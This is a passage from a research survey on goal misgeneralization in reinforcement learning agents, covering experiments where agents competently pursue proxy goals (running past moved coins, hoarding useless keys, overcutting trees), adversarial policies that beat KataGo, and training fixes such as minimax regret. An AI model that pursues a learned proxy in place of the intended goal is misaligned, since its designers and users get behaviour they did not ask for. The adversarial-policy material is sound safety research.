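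These experiments are stronger evidence for a goal than behaviour alone. The network represents a location, and changing the represented location changes where the agent goes, whereas a copycat driving policy repeats its last action whatever the outcome. However, the 11 channels track the cheese, which is the intended goal. For the corner, the researchers found only a pattern of activity that, when added, made the agent more likely to go there. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, so it is less clear how the network produces the wrong goal.

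### A yellow gem or a red line

In CoinRun and the first Maze experiment, agents learned to go to a place or in a direction instead of to an object. Langosco and colleagues used another version of Maze to test which features of an object an agent learns to pursue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner.

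Training did not distinguish between reaching lines and reaching yellow things, so whether this is a failure depends on which the designer wanted. If the reward was meant for reaching lines, the agent learned the wrong goal, but if it was meant for reaching yellow things, the agent generalised correctly.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to examine whether the agent's goal was in fact "reach yellow things". They found that when the game shrank its images for the agent, lines disappeared about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line. They removed both differences and used small mazes without dead ends, which reduced training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor.

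The researchers then trained 100 agents in the same way, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Nearly all remained good at getting through the maze.

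This happens because of how computers store colours. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects appear in the red and green channels as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

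An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red or the green colour channel. If it relies on the green channel, it detects the gem but not the red line, so it goes to the gem. When the choice is between the gem and a green line, it detects both and may choose the line because of its shape. An agent that relies on the red channel goes to the gem when the line is green, but may choose the line when it is red. An apparent preference for colour over shape can therefore depend on which channel the agent happened to use.

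Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this on black backgrounds by comparing each agent's choice between a red and a green line with its choice between the gem and a red line. One choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, so the channel explains much but not all of the behaviour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape after all.

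Of 512 further agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a handful of training runs would almost certainly have missed it. The experiments also show that people can misdescribe a goal that an agent pursues competently. The original agent seemed to be attracted to yellow, but its network may have been detecting something that has no everyday name.

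### Keys and Chests

The proxy goal in Keys and Chests was a means of earning the reward, whereas in CoinRun and Maze it only happened to coincide with the reward. Langosco and colleagues adapted Keys and Chests from Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects keys to open locks. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key for each chest it opens. It earns a reward only for opening chests.

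The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. The test mazes contained twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The extra keys could not earn it more reward, and collecting them delayed the reward for opening that chest.

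Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn because keys provide more frequent signs of progress than chests do.

Sometimes the agent was distracted by the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying. It spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures and left the remaining chests closed. This behaviour supports the view that the agent learned the wrong goal of collecting keys. But it also looks like a breakdown, because the agent mistakes pictures of keys for real ones and makes no progress towards any goal it could reach.

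### When success changes the environment

In these Procgen experiments, researchers rearranged the environment before the test. Shah and colleagues show that an agent's own actions can also cause such a change.

Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. Collecting an apple gives a reward of +1, and being caught without a shield gives -1. If the agent has a shield, a collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

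The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to much the same behaviour. Later in the long episodes, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters. They kept collecting shields, which were no longer useful, and got fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes.

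The agent received rewards for apples but never for picking up a shield. The information needed to learn the right goal was therefore present in training, but pursuing the wrong goal reduced the agent's reward too little for training to remove it. The failure was also partial, since the agent shifted somewhat towards apples once the monsters were gone, though less than it should have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

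In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns +1 for each tree it chops down and never stops learning. The grid holds up to ten trees, and new ones grow faster when more are left. If n trees remain, the probability that a new one appears is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

The probability is about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. An agent does best in the long run if it leaves enough trees standing.

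At first, the agent acted at random and rarely chopped a tree, so there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it earned more reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had learned to chop even when only a few trees were left, and it cleared all the trees from nearly all of the 256 copies of the grid it was learning in. It then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were few, and much later it settled on chopping mainly when there were seven or more. In a version where no tree could grow back once all were gone, it never recovered.

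Shah and colleagues count the period of overcutting as goal misgeneralization, because all the agent's experience up to then was consistent with "chop as fast as possible". One could also say the agent had not finished learning. Their definition applies only if a little tuning would have been enough to make the agent chop sustainably. The agent took a long time to recover, but this doesn't show whether a little tuning would have been enough, since an agent without trees has hardly any experience to learn from.

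### The partner-following agent

The agent that follows a misleading partner to the wrong spheres is the most natural of these examples, because another research team built it to study how agents learn from one another and did not intend the failure. Its low score with a misleading partner is an average over 100 random worlds.

The agent's input included the reward it had just received, so it could in principle have detected that following its partner was losing it points and started looking for the right order by itself. It didn't learn to do this because every partner in training was reliable. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through a training episode, so the agent learned to remember the order, but it had no need to learn to check whether the order was correct.

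Researchers usually classify this agent as an RL agent, but it was also trained to predict where its partner was. Although that objective did not reward following, it must have made the partner's position easily available to the network. The failure therefore shows what a mainly RL-trained agent can do, but it is weaker evidence that RL alone was responsible.

### How common the failure is

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. Langosco and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. For example, the 89% figure measures how often an agent chose the gem in mazes built to force a choice, not how often RL agents learn wrong goals. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating that frequency by varying many features that stay fixed during training and counting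 how many of them lead to a wrong goal.

These experiments also don't compare RL with imitation, so although they show that RL agents can pursue wrong goals, they don't show that RL makes this more likely. If an expert always found the coin at the right end of the level, its recorded actions would be equally consistent with "get the coin" and "go right". A policy cloned from those actions might also run past a coin that had been moved.

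More recent studies vary the training more systematically. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze tasks in which they could control how often training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is in the top left corner in most training levels. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese is on a dish in most training levels, but the two are in different places in the test. Their version of *Keys and Chests* has three keys and ten chests in most training levels, and ten keys and three chests in the test.

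The researchers scored each agent on both the intended goal and the proxy goal. In the test levels, agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy goal, which is clearer evidence that they were pursuing the wrong goal than a low score alone.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. In *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests*, standard RL training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In *Cheese on a Dish*, about 1% was enough. A small share of such levels can fail partly because ignoring them barely lowers the agent's average reward. If the maximum reward per level is 1, and 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 per level on average. Training may stop improving the agent before it removes a loss that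 small.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that look for levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than it could. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is not in the corner, so these methods show it such levels more often. In *Cheese in the Corner*, all of them kept the agent from learning the wrong goal when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner. In *Keys and Chests*, one of them did worse than standard training. It estimated the best possible score on a level from the agent's highest score there so far, and the agent seldom got a high score by chance on levels with few chests.

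*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the widest survey of what RL agents pursue in unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a blue ring. Twelve agents learned to find a single object, and the other 96 learned one object and then another. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that the agents had never seen.

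Brown and Young wanted to know whether the agents' choices were erratic or followed a consistent order of preference. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

To be consistent in this demanding sense, an agent that chooses A over B twice as often as the reverse, and B over C three times as often, must choose A over C six times as often. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects.

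This is the best evidence so far that RL agents tend to behave coherently with unfamiliar goals, at least in mazes that otherwise resemble the training mazes. But the consistency score depends only on which object an agent reached more often. Attempts in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps don't lower the score, so an agent could score well and still get stuck often. A consistent order also doesn't have to come from several separate goals. The agents tended to choose objects that resembled their training object, so the scores may partly measure how similarly the network represents two objects.

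The agents usually favoured shape over colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the yellow gem. The agents also continued to favour features of the first object they had learned to find, even if the second object lacked those features.

Brown and Young explain these traces with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal object's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent that trains on a blue cross ends with a value of 2 for "blue" and 2 for "cross". If it then trains on a red cross, "cross" already contributes 2, and training splits the remaining 2 equally between "cross" and "red". The values are then 3 for "cross", 2 for "blue" and 1 for "red". Offered a blue ring and a red ring, the agent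 should choose the blue one about 73% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded it for finding something red.

In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With a single set of 57 parameters, the model fitted the choices of 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When fitted only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order had a small effect.

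Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, all with the same algorithm and type of network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing the random seed alone could reverse an agent's preference. The model may therefore be better at predicting what a training sequence tends to produce than what any particular agent will do.

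## What decides whether a reinforcement learning agent breaks down or pursues a wrong goal

Whether an RL agent breaks down or pursues a wrong goal depends mostly on what varied during training and what changes afterwards. The agents that ran past coins and collected useless keys kept their skills because researchers had changed little besides the position or number of the objects. Other changes make RL agents break down, including some that a human player would barely notice.

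### Skills that work only on familiar levels

An agent can do well in training without learning much it can use elsewhere. In the Procgen experiment with a fixed sequence of levels, Cobbe and colleagues started every episode on the same first level and ended it when the agent failed. The agents rarely got past the twentieth level. They also scored poorly on levels in random order, which showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

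According to Langosco and colleagues, RL agents trained on too little variety tend to memorise simple action sequences. A series of jumps that clears the chasms in one level will soon make the agent fall into a chasm in another. Such an agent cannot competently pursue a wrong goal in a new level, because it lacks the skill to pursue any goal there.

The fixed sequence resembles the classic Atari games that researchers had long used to test RL agents, where an agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on random levels instead, adding levels beyond a certain number improved scores in many games, even on the training levels. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The researchers suggest that a wide range of levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

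### Small changes to the image

A skilled agent can still break down when its images change. The sphere-visiting agent did when researchers flipped its view, and the CoinRun agent did when they altered the contrast. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) shows that even small changes can be enough. Korkmaz took agents trained on Atari games and slightly altered every image they received. Rotations were between 1.4 and 5 degrees, and shifts were at most two pixels in any direction. For comparison, Korkmaz used a tailored attack, which uses the agent's own network to calculate changes to each image meant to make the agent choose a worse action. The table gives the percentage of performance lost.

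| Game | Tailored attack | Brightness and contrast | Blur | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 98.2 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| JamesBond | 45.1 | 91.3 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 86.5 |
| Pong | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Riverraid | 92.8 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| TimePilot | 56.7 | 66.3 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 62.3 |

The simple changes did about as much damage as the tailored attack, and often more. The changes in brightness and contrast were also less noticeable than the tailored attack in all five games, by a measure of how different two images look to people.

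These scores don't show what the agents did. In Pong, however, the blurred images lowered the score to −21, the lowest possible, which means the agent lost every point. Pong involves little more than returning the ball, so it is hard to think of another goal the agent could have been pursuing competently.

Korkmaz found that agents trained to resist tailored attacks were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of the simple changes. Training on one kind of altered image therefore doesn't necessarily protect an agent against another.

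### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A skilled agent can also fail when nobody tampers with its observations. KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. KataGo trains by playing against itself. The network learns from these games to predict the winner and to copy the moves the search favors, so this form of RL includes some imitation.

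In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These opponents could query KataGo's network while searching for moves, but otherwise they played normally, by placing stones or passing.

The first successful opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, then ended the game while ahead under the scoring rules in use. KataGo's pass would have been reasonable under the conventions of many human players, who would have agreed to remove the opponent's hopeless stones before counting.

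The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another opponent. The new opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

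Even amateurs could beat the opponent. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old opponent soon lost nearly every game. After further training, that opponent won 47% of games against the improved KataGo by using a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how often newly trained opponents beat each defended program.

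| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first of these results came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the other three came from variants of the ring. More search sometimes helped. The opponent that won 81% of games against the program trained in nine rounds won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the last opponent trained in those rounds still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

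KataGo normally uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might explain the weakness. The program with a different type of network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that trains only against an opponent of its own strength and style may never explore positions that neither side would choose.

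In these games KataGo misjudges the position, much as the language model with a mistaken map misjudged its maze, and plays moves that would be sensible if its judgment were right. It doesn't get stuck, and it appears to aim only at winning. The behavioural test also points to a gap in capability, because a little extra training was enough to beat one attacker but did not teach KataGo to judge rings in general. An RL agent can thus lack a particular skill while its other skills and its goal are intact.

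### Two conditions for a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues propose that an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal only if two conditions hold. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later.

Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every realistic task requires varied training, and complex environments contain many possible proxies. Whether the agent learns a wrong goal also depends on which goal is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn if it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

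The two conditions concern different kinds of variety. The CoinRun levels differed in their layout, enemies and graphics, so the agent learned to get past obstacles it had never seen. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent could not learn from these levels whether to look for the coin or go right. More levels of the same kind would have made it better at reaching the right-hand end, even when the coin was elsewhere. To learn the intended goal, it needed training levels with the coin in other places.

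In Brown and Young's mazes, the network's biases affected which features of the goal object an agent later pursued. A cross shape had the strongest influence on the agent's later choices, and the colour black had the weakest. An agent trained to find a black cross is therefore more likely to pursue crosses than black objects, even though both features predicted the reward equally well.

### How far the reward has to move

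To test how much the coin's position must vary in training to prevent a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of its training levels. They counted a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a wrong goal if it missed a moved coin and reached the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels made the wrong goal much less common, and larger shares reduced it further.

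In Maze, agents trained with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner, and the size of this region varied from 1 to 16 across training runs. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going straight there no longer always led to the cheese.

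The difference may depend on how much reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy. In the 2% of CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, an agent that simply went right could miss the coin. In Maze, the cheese moved in every level but stayed near the corner, so an agent could head for the corner first and look for the cheese once it was close. If so, an agent learns more from a few levels that clearly separate the two goals than from many that separate them slightly. But the games also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

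The variety can also come from longer episodes. In Monster Gridworld, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, then collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

### Choosing levels by regret

Designers often don't know which proxy an agent will learn, so they cannot easily choose levels that rule it out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied methods that select levels by regret, the reward that an agent misses by not playing a level as well as possible. For a policy π on a level θ,

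regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret on the mix of levels that is worst for it.

With a maximum reward of 1 per level, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average if only 1% of levels have the cheese elsewhere. On the worst mix, where every level has the cheese elsewhere, this average loss, or regret, can be as high as 1. Minimax regret training therefore penalises the agent far more than ordinary training does.

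Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about this contrast. In one of them, α is the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal, and ε is the shortfall allowed from the best average training reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, some policy within the allowed shortfall will fully pursue the proxy after training. If a share β of the later levels separates the goals, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in reward on each of them, that policy can lose more than βC on average. With β at 1 and C at 0.9, it can lose more than 90% of the maximum reward. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

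By contrast, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns an average reward within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, this follows because an optimal policy has zero regret on every level. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero, so a policy within ε of it has at most ε regret on each level.

In practice, the training program has to find the levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one method that stores such levels and replays them, and another that also makes random edits to them. They tried each method with two estimates of regret. One compared the agent's current score on a level with its best score there so far, and the other compared it with the best possible score, calculated exactly. The editing method with the exact calculation avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks, even when only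 one level in 100,000 distinguished the proxy from the intended goal.

The mazes were simple enough for a program to solve, so exact scores were available. Without those scores, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in *Keys and Chests* because it underestimated the best possible score on the levels that mattered most.

If no training level separates the goals, replaying levels cannot help, and editing them can help only if the edits can create such a level, for example by moving the cheese. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may specify it wrongly there.

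An agent that gets stuck also has high regret, so the same training can reduce breakdowns. Researchers had promoted these methods for that purpose before anyone tested whether they prevented wrong goals. The protection extends only to situations that the training program can generate. If it cannot produce mazes with blurred images, the theorem does not cover them.

KataGo also shows that guarantees for idealised training may not hold in practice. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, yet opponents exploited KataGo in nearly every game.

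### Learning more than one reward

When the training levels leave the goal uncertain, another remedy is to find several reward functions that fit the training data and let a person choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues did this on CoinRun with a method called ACE.

The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, mostly by moving right, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. The researchers showed a person one high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person chose the coin reward. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels where the coin had been moved, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

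Because a program that ignores the coin still gets it in 55.50% of levels, the useful figure is the improvement over that program.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, person chooses the reward | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The agent in the middle row had no human help. It tried to satisfy both candidate rewards, which is a sensible precaution when the two goals are compatible. It would work less well if pursuing one goal ruled out the other.

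In individual levels, the agent whose reward a person had chosen went back for the coin after passing it, whereas the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall.

Part of the improvement may come from training on levels with moved coins, which the ACE agents did and the ordinary agent did not. The method also requires images from the new environment before the agent can pursue the right goal there, so it cannot correct a failure the first time the agent meets an unexpected situation. It would not help if none of the candidate goals ACE finds were the intended one, and outsiders cannot easily check how ACE finds them because it is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on only one game.

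### What the change disrupts

An agent tends to lose its skill when its perception is corrupted, but to keep it when the proxy it learned stops correlating with the reward. The sphere-visiting agent gives the clearest comparison of the two failures, because its training was the same in both. Flipping its view disrupted its perception and destroyed its skill. The misleading partner broke only the link between following and reward, and the agent kept its skill. The CoinRun agent likewise kept its skills when the coin moved but lost them when image contrast changed.

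But a skill can depend on a correlation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so their heights are closely correlated. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that RL agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. Agents play worse when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves, even though the ball remains visible.

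A Pong agent relied on a shortcut instead of following the ball, which became clear only when the game was changed. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so it had seemed to be following the ball.

In CoinRun, the broken correlation concerned where the reward was, while in Pong it concerned how to return the ball. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly distinguish shortcuts in the reward an agent appears to pursue from shortcuts in its policy. A skilled agent can go to the wrong place when a correlation of the first kind breaks, but it can lose its skill when the broken correlation is one its policy needs in order to act.

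Policy shortcuts appear to be common. Blüml and colleagues created variations of Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, a chicken has to cross a road where the cars stand still. About 130 people each learned one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. Their average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. The RL agents' scores fell in most of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, although its average over a larger set of variations stayed above the human expert level.

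A lower score can result from either a breakdown or the pursuit of a wrong goal. Blüml and colleagues note that agents playing Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, put fighting enemies ahead of the rescue. One variation of the game removes the enemies. An agent could score badly there either because it has learned to seek fights or because it can no longer play.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and other properties, instead of the raw image. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores substantially. Using object lists therefore prevents breakdowns caused by colour changes, but the agent can still fail when a regularity it used in training no longer holds.

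## Direct comparisons of imitation and reinforcement learning on the same task

The experiments on cloned policies and on RL agents used different games, networks and amounts of data, and any of these could explain why the results differ. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers have to train the same model on the same task with each method. Several teams have done this with video games, a simulated robot arm and language models. Nearly all counted how often each model succeeded and did not classify its failures, although some described a few wrong outputs.

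### New levels in video games

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) compared behaviour cloning with online RL, the usual kind, and offline RL on the 16 Procgen games. Offline RL never acts during training, and learns instead from recordings of another agent's actions and the rewards they earned. It uses rewards, as online RL does, but learns from fixed data, as cloning does. If rewards alone helped agents cope with new levels, offline RL should beat cloning.

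The experts were agents trained with PPO, the online RL algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used. For each game, the researchers recorded a million steps of expert play on 200 levels, trained the other methods on these recordings and tested all the agents on 100 new levels. On average, the online RL agents did best on both familiar and new levels. Cloning came second, ahead of all three offline RL methods. The table compares cloning with one of these methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL).

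| Game | Cloning, familiar levels | Cloning, new levels | CQL, familiar levels | CQL, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.48 | 8.26 | 8.58 | 7.22 |
| Heist | 7.78 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 0.44 |
| Maze | 9.00 | 4.46 | 7.34 | 3.04 |
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| StarPilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 26.36 | 22.42 |

Offline RL did better than cloning in a few games, such as StarPilot, but rewards gave it no advantage overall. This suggests that online RL's advantage comes from practice. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) supports this. Its method learns a simulation of the game from recordings and lets the agent practise inside it. The method beat leading offline RL methods in all seven Procgen games tested.

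But the online agents also had more experience. In an experiment that varied the number of levels, they trained for 25 million steps, while the other methods received recordings of one million. Offline RL methods may have been at a disadvantage because researchers had developed them on single environments. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with recordings of mediocre play, offline RL matched or beat cloning in most games.

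The number of levels in the recordings mattered more than the number of steps. Keeping the total at one million steps but drawing them from more levels, up to 100,000, greatly improved results on new levels. Recording ten times as many steps on the original 200 levels hardly helped.

The cloned agent scored 8.26 out of 10 on CoinRun, which means it reached the coin in about 83% of new levels. Cloning can therefore teach an agent the skills it would need to run past a moved coin. But the coin was still at the right-hand end of these levels, so the score doesn't show whether the clone was heading for the coin or just going right.

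Mediratta and colleagues comment on the type of failure only for WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. On the training descriptions, the cloned agent earned a higher average score than an offline RL agent but bought exactly the right product slightly less often. The researchers suggest that the offline RL agent bought only when it was confident, while the cloned agent also bought products that were partly right.

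### A robot arm

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenVLA, an open model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. In the simulated task, the arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate.

One copy of the model learned by SFT from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program, and adding more did not improve it. Another copy learned by RL after a warm-up on 140 demonstrations, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly. Training for both included 16 tables, 16 objects and a range of positions. The last two columns show how much of its success rate under familiar conditions each model lost.

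| Test | SFT success | RL success | SFT loss | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Unfamiliar table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moves during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

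RL had the higher success rate in every row, but the size of its advantage depended on the type of shift. With an unfamiliar table or a noisy image, the two models' success rates fell by similar proportions. RL's advantage was greatest when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose or the object moved, both of which take the model away from the expert's path. During RL training, trial and error had moved the arm through a wide range of positions and angles, while the SFT model's movements stayed close to the planner's paths. This supports Ross and colleagues' argument that imitators fail where they have no examples of recovery.

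The SFT failures that Liu and colleagues describe look like breakdowns. Under strong visual noise, the arm repeatedly dropped the object just after grasping it. With an unfamiliar object, it got stuck trying to grasp what it was already holding. When a grasp failed or the object moved, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Earlier SFT models had often got stuck because they copied pauses in the planner's demonstrations. Removing the actions with almost no movement, about a third of the total, greatly reduced this problem.

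These descriptions come from a few selected examples, all of which show the RL model succeeding. Liu and colleagues do not describe the RL model's failures in the harder tests, which made up 20% to 33% of attempts. One test could have revealed a wrong goal, because it placed two unfamiliar objects on the table and named the one to move. The SFT model succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and the RL model in 57.8%, but these rates don't distinguish an arm that competently put the wrong object on the plate from one that dropped everything.

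The advantage also came from one RL algorithm, PPO, which did better than the two alternatives tested. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of training costs much more than SFT.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

For language models, the debate's slogan is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of the paper's tests is a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but the test prompt gives their values as 11, 12 and 13. With a 5, a 4, a jack and a 7, the training rule allows (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 = 24, but the same combination gives 26 under the new rule.

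Chu and colleagues found that RL-trained models handled changed rules, while SFT models kept applying the rules they had learned. They found the same contrast in a visual navigation task. However, the models needed some SFT before RL, because without it they did not reliably produce answers in the required format.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, followed two models through SFT and then RL on the same card game. Accuracy under the training rule rose throughout SFT, but accuracy under a new rule peaked early and then fell.

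| Model | New rule, best point in SFT | New rule, end of SFT | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

RL recovered three quarters of the performance Llama lost during SFT and nearly all of what Qwen lost, but neither model ended up better than it had been early in SFT. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores abilities that SFT has damaged, and cannot fully restore them if SFT continues too long. Comparing RL with a finished SFT model may therefore partly measure the effect of running SFT too long. Even at their best, these models failed on more than 80% of the problems, and Jin and colleagues do not describe the models' wrong equations.

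### Following the old rule

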